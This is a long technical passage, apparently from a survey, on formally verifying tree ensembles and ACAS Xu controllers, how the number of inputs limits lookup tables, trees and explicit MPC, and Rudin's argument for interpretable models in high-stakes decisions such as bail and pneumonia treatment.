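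A path can also include irrelevant inputs. The three-bit function from the explanation of decision diagrams returns 1 when y is 1 and at least one of x and z is 1. If x and z are 1 and y is 0, the full tree tests x, then z, then y, and returns 0. A reader might think all three inputs contributed, but the function returns 0 whenever y is 0.

For a single tree, a program can remove such tests quickly. It drops one test and checks the leaves that the remaining tests still allow. If they all have the same output, the dropped test was redundant. Finding the shortest explanation can be much harder, even for one tree. The chosen tests have to exclude every leaf with a different output, and choosing the fewest items that meet a long list of requirements is an NP-hard problem.

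For an ensemble or a network, even one check of whether a set of conditions guarantees an output can be hard. Checking whether "speed above 9 and distance at most 18" guarantees braking is the same task as proving an open-loop property with a verifier. A short explanation with a guarantee may therefore require a solver for either kind of model.

### How trees combine

A program can check a single tree leaf by leaf, but an ensemble's output depends on one leaf from every tree. T trees with L leaves each have up to L^T combinations of leaves, so 25 complete trees of depth 20 have up to 2^500. That is far more than the 2^300 on-off patterns of an ACAS Xu network.

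Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, prove that deciding whether an ensemble's total can ever be positive is NP-complete. Like the proof for networks, theirs encodes a 3-SAT puzzle. An input feature above 0.5 stands for "true", and each clause becomes a small tree. For "A or B or not C", the tree tests A, B and C, and has one leaf that it reaches only if A and B are false and C is true. With n clauses, that leaf is worth −n and every other leaf is worth 1. The total is n if an input satisfies every clause and at most −n + (n − 1) = −1 if it breaks any, so the total can be positive only if the puzzle has a solution.

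In practice, most combinations of leaves are often impossible or irrelevant. Suppose one tree adds 5 if the speed is above 6 and 1 otherwise, while another adds 4 if the speed is at most 3 and 2 otherwise. An engineer wants to prove that the total never reaches 8. Adding the largest leaf of each tree gives 9, which is inconclusive, so the program checks the first tree's two cases separately. If the speed is above 6, the second tree can add only 2, for a total of 7. Otherwise, the total is at most 1 + 4 = 5, so it never reaches 8.

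### VoTE and Veritas

In *Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* (2018), Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani presented a tool that goes through the combinations of leaves in a forest, skipping the impossible ones. They tested it on forests that use six inputs to predict whether two vehicles will collide. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) describes the tool's successor, VoTE, which also handles boosted trees and detects impossible combinations earlier.

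The table below gives VoTE's results on the vehicle problem. For each of 3,000 test cases, VoTE checked whether the prediction stayed correct when every input could change by up to 5% of its normalized scale. The last column shows how often the prediction stayed correct.

| Ensemble | Trees | Depth | Accuracy | Time for all cases | Robust cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 20 | 10 | 90.4% | 56 s | 48.9% |
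| Random forest | 20 | 20 | 94.2% | 367 s | 29.5% |
| Random forest | 25 | 20 | 94.5% | 2,520 s | 29.6% |
| Boosted trees | 20 | 5 | 93.4% | 1 s | 44.5% |
| Boosted trees | 20 | 10 | 95.5% | 26 s | 34.4% |
| Boosted trees | 25 | 15 | 96.0% | 511 s | 33.8% |

Five extra trees made the deep forest seven times slower to check and only 0.3 percentage points more accurate. Twenty boosted trees of depth 10 were more accurate than the largest forest and about 100 times faster to check. A designer who chose the model on accuracy alone could easily make the proof take much longer than necessary. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) found a similar pattern on other data. Forests took about ten times as long to verify as boosted trees, and verification time grew exponentially with model size.

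The number of inputs matters too. On images with 784 pixels, the 2018 tool had not finished listing every combination for a forest of only five trees of depth 10 when the researchers stopped it after 72 hours. When trees test different pixels, their conditions rarely conflict, so the tool can rule out few combinations.

A later version of VoTE avoids listing every combination. As in the example with two trees, it first calculates bounds on the total and splits on another tree only if the bounds are inconclusive. In *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2021) used this version to check 150 boosted trees of depth 10 on a test set of about 10,000 images. VoTE failed to settle 68 of the images within a minute each. The task was narrower than in 2018 because each pixel could change by less than one grey level out of 255.

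*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* introduced Veritas, a tool that builds up combinations one tree at a time and always extends the one that could still reach the highest total. In the example, it would pursue the case with a bound of 7 first. After completing that combination, it could stop, because the other case cannot exceed 5.

If Veritas runs out of time, it still returns an upper limit on the output and usually a concrete input whose output is close to that limit. For example, if the output must stay below 10 and the upper limit after a minute is 9, Veritas has proved the property without finding the true maximum. On randomly generated problems, Veritas found the exact maximum three to five times as often as the earlier method by Chen and colleagues.

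An ensemble can be easy to check and still be unreliable. Kantchelian and colleagues compared several kinds of model on handwritten digits and found that tree ensembles could be made to fail with smaller changes to the images than any other kind, including a neural network. Training a boosted ensemble on millions of such altered images made it the most robust model in the comparison without reducing its accuracy.

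### Tree ensembles on ACAS Xu

In the 2021 study, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani also replaced the public ACAS Xu networks with ensembles of 200 boosted trees of depth 10. They sampled two million inputs for each network, trained an ensemble on half and tested it on the rest. The ensembles gave the same advisory as the networks more than 95% of the time. VoTE then checked the ten standard properties on a single processor core.

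Properties 3 and 4 held for all 42 ensembles tested, as they had for the networks. VoTE took about a second per ensemble on average, while Reluplex had taken about 11 minutes per network for property 3 and 5 minutes for property 4. VoTE took half a minute on property 7 and ten minutes on property 8.

Most of that advantage has since disappeared. The VoTE checks took about 15 minutes in total, while Vibecheck took about ten minutes for the networks in 2026. Vibecheck ran on a graphics processor and benefited from five more years of research, so the comparison does not show that networks are easier to verify.

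The ensembles violated properties 6 and 9, which Reluplex had proved for the corresponding networks. The researchers had removed every example that violated a property from the training data, but training on the remaining examples did not guarantee correct behaviour on inputs between them.

The ensembles probably also use much more memory than the networks. If every tree is complete, each ensemble has 200 × 1,024 leaves with five numbers per leaf, or about 4 megabytes at four bytes per number. All 45 ensembles would need about 184 megabytes, while the networks need 2.4 megabytes. A plain table of the advisories at all 120 million original grid points would need 45 megabytes at three bits each, and it would have no errors at those points. A boosted ensemble of that size therefore has few advantages for this task.

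### Ensembles that act as controllers

A closed-loop proof needs many solver queries, so the speed of each query matters more. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues compared tree ensembles with the neural networks the ensembles had learned to imitate. The tasks included stacking blocks, driving a small robot and moving aircraft parts through an Airbus storage area without filling all the racks.

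Their program groups states by the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as "is more than one rack free?" For each pair of groups, it uses Veritas to check whether the controller could choose an action that leads from the first to the second. If no chain of groups connects a starting state to an unsafe one, the controller is safe. If a chain exists, it may be a false alarm, so the program adds questions to separate the states and repeats the check.

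With one exception, the ensembles on the tasks with whole-number states were faster to verify than their networks, often by orders of magnitude. The program proved some of the ensembles safe within seconds, while the proofs for their networks were unfinished after 12 hours. The ensembles performed about as well as the networks on most tasks, although training good ones for the aircraft parts was sometimes hard. Veritas was essential because general-purpose solvers were at least ten times slower on all but the smallest problems.

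Schubert and Höller's 2026 paper, *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, uses decision diagrams instead. Their program works forwards from the starting states and stores the set of reachable states as a binary decision diagram. At each step, it translates the ensemble's decisions into diagrams for only the states it has just reached. The table compares its running times, in seconds, with those of the 2024 method on the same computers.

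| Task | Trees | Depth | 2024 method | Decision diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 6 | 20 | 8 | 3,153 | 138 |
| Blocksworld 6 | 10 | 10 | 2,118 | 12 |
| Blocksworld 8 | 30 | 8 | 12,140 | 1,459 |
| Transport | 10 | 4 | 1,075 | 2 |
| Transport | 20 | 15 | Not solved | Not solved |

The diagram method solved 27 of the 30 problems and the 2024 method solved 26. Other versions of the diagram method, which translate the whole ensemble before the search begins, solved two of the remaining three. No method solved the last one, which had an ensemble of 20 trees of depth 8, so even modest ensembles can still be too hard for all of them. Schubert and Höller did not test neural networks, so their results don't show whether ensembles still have a lead over neural networks.

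Ensembles are also easier to repair than networks. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues correct a bad decision by making the smallest possible change to the leaf values that produced it. Only one leaf per tree affects the decision in a given state, whereas any weight in a network may affect it. The change may also alter decisions in other states that share those leaves, which can fix similar faults but means engineers have to repeat any earlier proofs.

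They also describe a more precise repair, which adds a tree that penalizes the bad action in that one state. Each repair of this kind adds another tree, so the ensemble grows with the number of faults. They prefer changing the leaves because that correction can generalize. Across 13 kinds of task, their repairs made the controllers safer, usually without making them less likely to reach their goals. But attempts to prove the repaired controllers safe often ran out of time.

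### Replacing an ensemble with one tree

An ensemble can always be rewritten as a single tree that makes the same decisions. The 18 one-test trees in the braking example become the single tree with 19 leaves. In general, though, the single tree may need a separate leaf for each possible combination of leaves from the original trees, so it can be far too large to build.

When Schubert and Höller converted whole ensembles exactly into decision diagrams before searching, their best method solved 25 of the 30 problems within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary tree would often be larger than a diagram because it cannot share repeated parts. A person could not read such a model, but a program could check it without considering combinations of trees.

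A tree small enough to read usually has to make some decisions differently from the ensemble. For the braking rule, one such tree has three tests: if the speed is at most 3, coast; otherwise, if the distance is at most 10, brake; otherwise, if the speed is at most 8, coast; otherwise, brake. It matches the ensemble in 88 of the 100 cells, and a tree with seven tests can match 94.

Six of the three-test tree's 12 errors are failures to brake. For example, at a speed of 8 and a distance of 12, the tree outputs "coast" where the rule requires braking. As with the ACAS Xu networks, the overall accuracy does not show this.

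*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) uses a tree to explain a more complicated model. As with the trees that imitate networks, a proof about the small tree is useful only if the tree replaces the original model, in which case the system makes the tree's errors. Using fewer or shallower trees is less drastic. In Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2018 tests, a forest of ten trees of depth 20 was 94.0% accurate and took 3 seconds to check. With 25 trees, the accuracy was 94.5% and the check took an hour and a half.

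### Whether size defeats the purpose

The case for ensembles is that a proof does not require anyone to read the model. Jain and colleagues suggest that where a full proof is feasible at all, ensembles often balance performance and ease of verification better than neural networks, though they say this hypothesis needs much more work.

The checking program can also be simpler. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani argue that their 2018 method is simple enough for engineers to certify an implementation for safety-critical use. VoTE reproduces the training software's arithmetic, including its precision and order of operations, which reduces the risk that rounding will invalidate a proof.

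The argument against large ensembles is that they give up transparency, the main reason for choosing trees. Breslow and Aha (1997), in *Simplifying decision trees*, noted that many automatically generated trees are too large and complex for their users to understand. A designer who cannot read the ensemble has to rely on a solver, as with a neural network, and may need much more memory.

The objection is persuasive for open-loop properties of small networks, since solvers now settle the ACAS Xu properties in seconds. The argument for ensembles is stronger for closed-loop proofs, which may require thousands of solver queries, so any difference in speed adds up. But Jain and colleagues compared ensembles with networks using the network solvers of 2024, and a fair test would have to use today's much faster ones.

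## How the number of inputs limits tables and trees

ACAS Xu suits a lookup table partly because it has only seven inputs. A grid with n values for each of d inputs has n^d cells, so every extra input multiplies the size of the table by n. With 40 values per input, three inputs give 64,000 cells, six give 4.1 billion and ten give about 10^16.

### From 54 thousand cells to 10^1888

When inputs have different numbers of values, the number of cells is the product of those numbers. Christensen and colleagues give the grids for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and an estimate for the full range of flight conditions in the ACAS Xu standard. Jia and Rinard give the grid with added speeds, and Boniol and colleagues give the grid of the 2020 tables. The last column assumes a million evaluations per second.

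| Problem | Inputs | Grid | Cells | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizontalCAS, one subsystem | 3 | 32 × 41 × 41 | 53,792 | 0.05 s |
| The same with four values for each speed | 5 | 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 | 860,672 | 0.9 s |
| VerticalCAS, one subsystem | 4 | 65 × 39 × 39 × 41 | 4,053,465 | 4 s |
| ACAS Xu, one previous advisory | 6 | 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 | 89,799,840 | 90 s |
| ACAS Xu, full range, one subsystem | 5 | Finer spacing | About 1.2 billion | 20 min |
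| Greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels | 784 | 256^784 | About 10^1888 | – |

The full-range estimate has fewer inputs than the row above it but many more cells, because its spacing is finer. A grid with 49 distances, 41 values for each angle and 121 for each speed (one every 5 knots up to 600) would give this total. The 2020 tables use only 12 values for each speed, which alone makes them about 100 times smaller.

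No computer could hold a lookup table with an entry for every possible camera image. Even an icon of 16 by 16 black or white pixels has about 10^77 possible patterns, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Almost all of these patterns are noise that no camera would record, but no one has a rule for listing only the rest.

### When a tree can ignore most inputs

A tree stores only the tests it needs. The rule "brake if the distance is below 10 metres" takes one test, even if the car measures 99 other things. A table with the same 100 inputs would have about 10^30 cells even if each input had only two values. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) notes that a tree of depth t has at most 2^t leaves, regardless of the number of inputs. A tree can also use different inputs in different situations, such as testing the intruder's speed only when the intruder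 is close.

Testing only a few inputs is a weakness when the input is an image. A decision tree of depth 20 uses at most 20 pixels to classify a 784-pixel image.

### Why slanted boundaries need so many leaves

The braking rule needs 19 leaves on a 10 by 10 grid because its boundary is slanted. With more inputs, the number of leaves grows very quickly. Suppose there are three inputs, each from 0 to 9, and the output is "yes" if their sum is above 13. The cells (4, 5, 4) and (5, 4, 4) both add up to 13, so the output for both is "no". Each leaf covers a box of cells, and any box that contains these two also contains (5, 5, 4), which adds up to 14 and has the output "yes". The two cells therefore can't share a leaf, and the same is true of any other two cells that add up to 13.

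Cells with a sum of 14 cannot share a leaf either. Taking the smaller value of each input in any two of them gives a cell in the same box with a sum of 13 or less. The tree therefore needs at least one leaf for every cell with either sum. Counting those cells for a threshold near the middle of the range gives these minimums:

| Inputs | Cells in the table | Leaves in the tree, at least | Numbers in one linear unit |
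|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 19 | 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 150 | 4 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1,330 | 5 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 109,999 | 7 |

With six inputs, the tree has at best a ninth as many leaves as the table has cells.

The argument also applies to pixels. Suppose the output is "yes" if more than half the pixels in a 5 by 5 black-and-white patch are black. A tree needs at least 10.4 million leaves, while a linear unit needs 25 weights and a bias. A binary decision diagram needs only 169 tests, because it can merge branches that have the same numbers of black and white pixels so far. The example is therefore not evidence against exact models in general.

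Finding a small tree can be hard even when one exists. *The Influence of Dimensions on the Complexity of Computing Decision Trees* (2022) notes that when the number of inputs is unlimited, finding the smallest axis-aligned tree is NP-hard, even if one of the two labels may appear on only one leaf. The problem becomes tractable if both the tree and the number of inputs are small.

These minimums apply to trees that copy a rule exactly, and an approximate tree can be much smaller. Bastani and colleagues needed only three nodes for cart-pole, which has four inputs, but 9,757 for the half-cheetah, a runner with several joints. The tasks also differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with trees needing more nodes as the number of inputs grows.

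### What the remedies give up

An uneven grid saves space by using many values where decisions change quickly and few elsewhere. HorizontalCAS uses 32 distances between 0 and 56,000 feet. According to Jia and Rinard, an even grid containing the same points could have steps of at most 5 feet, so it would need 11,201 distances. But the designer of an uneven grid has to know where detail matters, and the table is less accurate where the grid is sparse. Each extra input still multiplies the table's size. Li and You (2026) note in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control* that engineers generally use search-tree approximations only for systems with few inputs.

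Jia and Rinard also suggest rounding closely related inputs together. If two working speed sensors with 12 values each never differ by more than one step, only 34 of the 144 combinations can occur. But the system then needs a separate rule for the other 110, which could occur if a sensor is faulty.

Splitting a system into subsystems does not necessarily reduce the total number of table cells. The 40 subsystems of HorizontalCAS have only 2.15 million cells in total, although Christensen and colleagues say theład system was split because a single input space would be intractably large. Splitting helps when the sizes of the parts are added instead of multiplied. ACAS Xu, for example, looks up each intruder separately and then combines the scores. A single table for two intruders would need five more inputs, which would increase the number of states from 90 million to about 7 × 10^14. However,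 the combined scores only approximate the best action for both intruders, because the dynamic programming did not cover both together.

Dropping an input saves the most memory, but it also narrows what a proof covers. HorizontalCAS fixes both speeds, which makes it 144 times smaller than it would be with 12 values for each, but a proof about it does not cover other speeds. Engineers can drop an input without loss only if changing it never changes the decision.

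A tree can also test weighted sums of its inputs, so that one test replaces the many single-input tests needed to approximate a slanted boundary. Checking whether a leaf with slanted boundaries overlaps an unsafe region then means solving a set of linear inequalities instead of comparing pairs of numbers. Training is also harder, because there are far more possible tests to choose from. *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundations* (2025) puts the number of useful axis-aligned tests at roughly the number of examples times the number of inputs, or 6,000 for 1,000 examples and six inputs. A slanted cut can pass through any six of the examples, which gives about 10^15 candidates. With many inputs, the tests also become hard to interpret, and one that weighs 784 pixels is no easier to read than a unit in a neural network.

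### Moving the uncertainty into perception

When the input is an image, designers can use a neural network to extract a few numbers from it and give those to a decision tree. The tree can then be small and provably correct, but the proof doesn't cover how the network extracts the numbers.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle from a camera image, and a tree uses that estimate to decide whether to brake. An engineer proves that the tree's output is always to brake when its inputs are a speed of 8 or more and a distance of 6 metres or less. If the obstacle is 6 metres away but the network estimates 20, the tree's output at a speed of 8 is to coast, which would be right if the obstacle were 20 metres away. The car then doesn't brake, even though the proof is still valid.

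The rule does show how accurate the network has to be. At a speed of 8, the car should brake at any distance below 16 metres, so it will brake for an obstacle 6 metres away as long as the estimate is less than 10 metres too high. Testing whether the network stays within this limit is easier than testing whether a network that controls the brakes directly always chooses the right action. But proving that it always stays within the limit would require a precise description of every image that shows an obstacle at 6 metres, in any weather and from any angle. Testing gives only statistical evidence. If 1,000 independent test images produce no errors, the error rate is probably below about 0.3%, but this applies only to images like those in the test.

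Bastani and colleagues, whose Pong tree also started from extracted numbers, consider this reasonable in safety-critical systems because most proofs already need a model of the system's physics in terms of the same numbers. Their argument is convincing for aircraft that measure each other's positions with radar or radio, because engineers can measure the errors of those sensors. ACAS Xu allows for these errors by averaging scores over several plausible positions. The argument is weaker for cameras, because a network can be wrong by any amount on an unusual image.

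### Controllers stored as linear regions

Engineers often use model predictive control (MPC) for chemical plants, power converters and robots. The controller uses a model of the system to find the best sequence of actions for the next N steps, subject to limits such as a maximum force. It applies the first action, measures the new state and starts again. Some hardware cannot solve this optimization problem quickly enough, and *A Neural Network Architecture to Learn Explicit MPC Controllers from Data* (2019) notes that safety regulations can also rule out solving it during operation.

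Explicit MPC solves the optimization problem in advance for every state. If the model and the limits are linear and the cost is quadratic, the state space divides into regions with flat sides, and the best action in each region is a linear formula. The controller stores these regions and formulas as a table. For example, suppose the ideal force is −2 times the position but must stay between −1 and 1. The table has three regions. Below a position of −0.5 the force is 1, above 0.5 it is −1, and in between it is −2 times the position.

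Each region corresponds to a different set of limits that the planned actions reach. With one force, each of the N planned values can be at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between, which allows 3^N combinations, or 2,187 for 7 steps and 59,049 for 10. Limits on the state can add more. *Fast Explicit Machine Learning-Based Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Processes* (2024) describes a method for nonlinear systems that also divides every planned action into segments. With two state variables, one action and ten segments each, there can be 10^7 regions for a horizon of 5 steps and 10^12 for 10. Lengthening the horizon therefore increases the number of regions as much as adding inputs does.

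Karg and Lucia compared such tables with small ReLU networks on two systems with four state variables each (*Efficient Representation and Approximation of Model Predictive Control Laws via Deep Learning*, 2018).

| | Two masses on springs | Pendulum on a cart |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 7 steps | 10 steps |
| Regions in the table | 2,317 | 1,638 |
| Size of the table | 691.9 kB | 444.7 kB |
| Size of the network | 1.93 kB | 4.77 kB |
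| Extra time to settle with the network | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The pendulum has far fewer than 59,049 regions, so the worst-case formula can greatly overestimate the number for a particular system. But the tables are around 100 to 360 times larger than the networks, which ran on a cheap microcontroller with 32 kilobytes of working memory. Karg and Lucia also tried to speed up the table with a search tree that tests weighted sums of the state variables. For the pendulum with a horizon of two steps, the tree reduced the memory by 21.9%. For horizons of three steps or more, computing the tree was intractable.

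The networks lose the table's exact guarantee. Karg and Lucia used many simulated runs to find a set of starting states from which the network appeared safe. For the pendulum, this set covered 53.3% of the starting states from which the exact controller succeeds. They were over 99.9% confident that at most 3% of runs starting in this set would violate the limits. They recommend a fallback controller for safety-critical uses.

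The number of inputs at which engineers switch to networks depends on the horizon, the limits and the available memory. *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control* (2025), which concerns treatment for type 1 diabetes, says that the table often has too many regions for embedded memory. *Accounting for Optimal Control in the Sizing of Isolated Hybrid Renewable Energy* (2026) calls the table generally infeasible for larger systems and describes training a network to imitate the controller instead. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that explicit MPC quickly becomes intractable with many states or limits. Engineers can still solve the problem during operation, and *Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets* (2019) notes that no one had shown explicit MPC working on problems as large as those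 online solvers handle.

### The grid returns in the proof

A neural network may also need to be much larger when there are many inputs. Karg and Lucia prove that ReLU networks can represent any explicit MPC table exactly, but their construction may need as many layers as there are regions. Li and You give size limits for approximate networks that do not depend explicitly on the number of regions. Their limits build on a general result about continuous functions. For a function of n inputs with a limited slope, this result implies that halving the error can require multiplying the product of width and depth by about 2^(n/2), which is 4 for four inputs and about 1,000 for twenty. Networks do better in practice when the function is simpler than the worst case.

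Guaranteeing that a network is accurate everywhere can also require a grid. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) describes a controller that tolerates small errors in its actions and a network trained to stay within that tolerance. The network's output is limited in how steeply it can change, so an error that is small at one point cannot become large nearby. In the paper's example, a chemical reactor with four state variables, the allowed error is 0.05, and the network has to be within 0.01 at every training point, so the error can grow by at most 0.04 between points. The slopes of the original controller and the network add up to at most 6.65, so every state must be within 0.04 / 6.65 = 0.006 of a training point.

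This took 6,417,883 points, or about 50 along each input. Two more inputs at the same density would take about 16 billion. The aircraft computer or microcontroller doesn't have to store these points, only the finished network's roughly 2,300 weights and biases. Running the network is also 35 times faster than solving the original problem. But the guarantee is weaker than one from exhaustively checking a table. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the original controller's maximum slope from 10,000 sample points, and a steeper slope between those points would invalidate the calculation. The calculation also assumes that each state has a nearby training point in the same smooth region, which close spacing alone does not ensure.

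### Solvers do not have to list the inputs

Exact verification of a neural network has its own size limit, but it can cover far more inputs than anyone could list. For example, changing each pixel of a 28 by 28 image by at most one grey level gives up to 3^784, or about 10^374, images. A solver can cover all of them in one proof if few enough units are undecided, because it works with ranges of values instead of separate images.

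Having few inputs helps the solver too. In a network with two inputs and 50 units in the first layer, each unit switches on or off along a straight line. Fifty lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, so at most 1,276 of the 2^50 on-off patterns can occur. With five inputs, the limit is about 2.4 million patterns. With 50 or more inputs, all 2^50 patterns, about 10^15, can occur.

Rounding the inputs makes a network with few inputs easy to check, but rounding the arithmetic inside it can make the network harder to verify with a solver. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proves that verifying networks with rounded arithmetic is PSPACE-hard when properties refer to individual bits of the numbers. For ordinary networks, the problem is NP-complete.

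For a controller with three to six inputs, an engineer can therefore often either list the cases or use a solver. With hundreds of inputs, only the solver is practical, and the properties it checks usually concern small changes to particular examples. A solver cannot prove that a car brakes for every image of a pedestrian until someone defines that set of images mathematically.

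## The case for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

The argument for using a simple model in decisions such as granting bail or treating a patient is that judges, doctors and the people affected can understand it. This differs from the main reason given so far for choosing a table or tree, which is that a program can check it. The inputs to bail and treatment decisions are facts about people, and no table lists the right answers.

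### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) gives the best-known version of this argument. She calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Companies often pair a black box with an explanation, a second, simpler model that approximates it. An explanation that matches the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. Rudin argues that every such explanation must be wrong for some inputs, because one that always matched the black box could replace it.

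An explanation can also match a model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only inputs that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history, in a way that a linear model cannot capture.

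The claim that explanations must be wrong is too general. It holds for a simple model that approximates a whole black box, but an exact statement about some of the black box's decisions can be correct, such as "every car with a speed above 9 and a distance of at most 18 brakes". Such a statement does not cover what the black box does in other cases.

Rudin also argues that black boxes are often unnecessary. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, such as age or blood pressure, short rule lists and logistic regression (which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability) often predict about as well as neural networks and boosted trees. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The team gained more from reading the models, which exposed errors in the data that they could then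 correct.

Complicated models also cause practical problems. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If people filling in the forms get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three inputs. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and some may not know that they need to.

Rudin concludes that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to use a black-box model. She proposes banning such models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models are at the same task.

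The stronger rule would be hard to enforce, because failing to find such a model does not prove that none exists. "Equally accurate" also needs a margin, because two models that are each right 65% of the time can easily score two percentage points apart on separate samples of 1,000 people. The weaker rule avoids most of these difficulties. Rudin acknowledges that the stronger rule, applied too broadly, could discourage companies from building useful models, since they profit from secrecy. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model.

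### Three rules for predicting arrest

Rudin's main example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years of release:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict arrest.
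4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS have similar rates of both kinds of error, and neither is very accurate. Dressel and Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on data from the same county, while a linear model using only age and the number of previous convictions was right about 67% of the time.

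The rules are easy to dispute. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see that the list predicts his arrest because of his age and sex, and his lawyer can argue that this is unfair.

The comparison is weaker evidence against complicated models than it looks, though, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin notes that it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret model with many inputs had no advantage in accuracy, but it doesn't show whether machine learning could have done better. Rudin's stronger evidence comes from two studies of many types of crime, in which interpretable methods were about as accurate as standard machine-learning methods.

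### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts the project. The neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

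Another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a system that followed this rule might have sent these patients home without that treatment. The researchers could have removed asthma from the neural network, but they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

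That choice reduced accuracy at the time. Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each input and from some pairs of inputs, on pneumonia data. The model had an AUC of about 0.86, slightly better than a random forest's 0.85. The asthma effect appeared as a single term, which an expert could correct.

Testing on more data of the same kind would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in the test set had also received intensive care. Correcting the asthma term might even have lowered the model's score.

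### Why a simple, accurate model may exist

For a given data set and class of models, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that when this set is large, it is reasonable to expect some models in it to have other useful properties, such as simplicity.

Suppose a model predicts high risk above a threshold age, and we call it simple if that age is a multiple of 5. Every threshold is then within 2.5 years of a simple one. If the best threshold is 37.2 but anything from 31 to 44 works almost as well, the Rashomon set includes the simple thresholds 35 and 40. If only thresholds from 36.8 to 37.6 work well, the set includes no simple model.

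*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives a general condition under which the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one, contains simple models. If every complicated model has a simple one within a distance δ, then every ball of radius δ inside the set contains a simple model. The more separate balls fit inside the set, the more simple models it must contain.

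Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise enlarges the set of models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. A calculation shows one way this can happen. Suppose a complicated model identifies the likelier of two outcomes for one more person in 100 than a simple model does. If the likelier outcome always happened, the complicated model would be 1 percentage point more accurate. If it happens only 65% of the time, the complicated model is right about that person 65% of the time and the simple model 35%, so the difference in accuracy is only 0.3 points. With smaller differences between models, more of them fall within any fixed margin of the best.

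*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests running several different algorithms on the data to guess the size of the Rashomon set without measuring it directly. If the algorithms perform about equally well, the set is probably large.

The argument applies only when outcomes are noisy and a simple class of models can approximate the complicated ones. The braking rule has no noise, and axis-aligned trees approximate it badly, since a tree needs at least 19 leaves to get every cell right. ACAS Xu also has one correct advisory for each state in its table, so the argument gives little reason to expect that a small tree could reproduce the table.

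A large Rashomon set also has a drawback: equally accurate models can make different predictions about the same person, so the choice of model may decide whether that person goes free. Rudin sees the variety as an advantage because experts can pick the model they find most sensible. But *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can contain very different patterns, so readers should be careful about treating one model's pattern as a fact about the world.

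### How to find the simple model

Ordinary tree-building algorithms choose one test at a time, so they can miss good trees. Suppose patients react badly when they take either of two drugs alone, but not when they take both or neither, and all four combinations are equally common. Testing for one drug still leaves half the predictions wrong, so an algorithm that only adds tests that help immediately won't add any. A tree that tests for both drugs gets every prediction right.

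An optimal-tree algorithm scores the tree as a whole. It minimizes the fraction of wrong predictions plus λ times the number of leaves, where λ is the penalty for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least 1 percentage point to be worth adding. In the drug example, a tree with one leaf scores 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.51, while the tree with four leaves scores 0 + 0.04 = 0.04.

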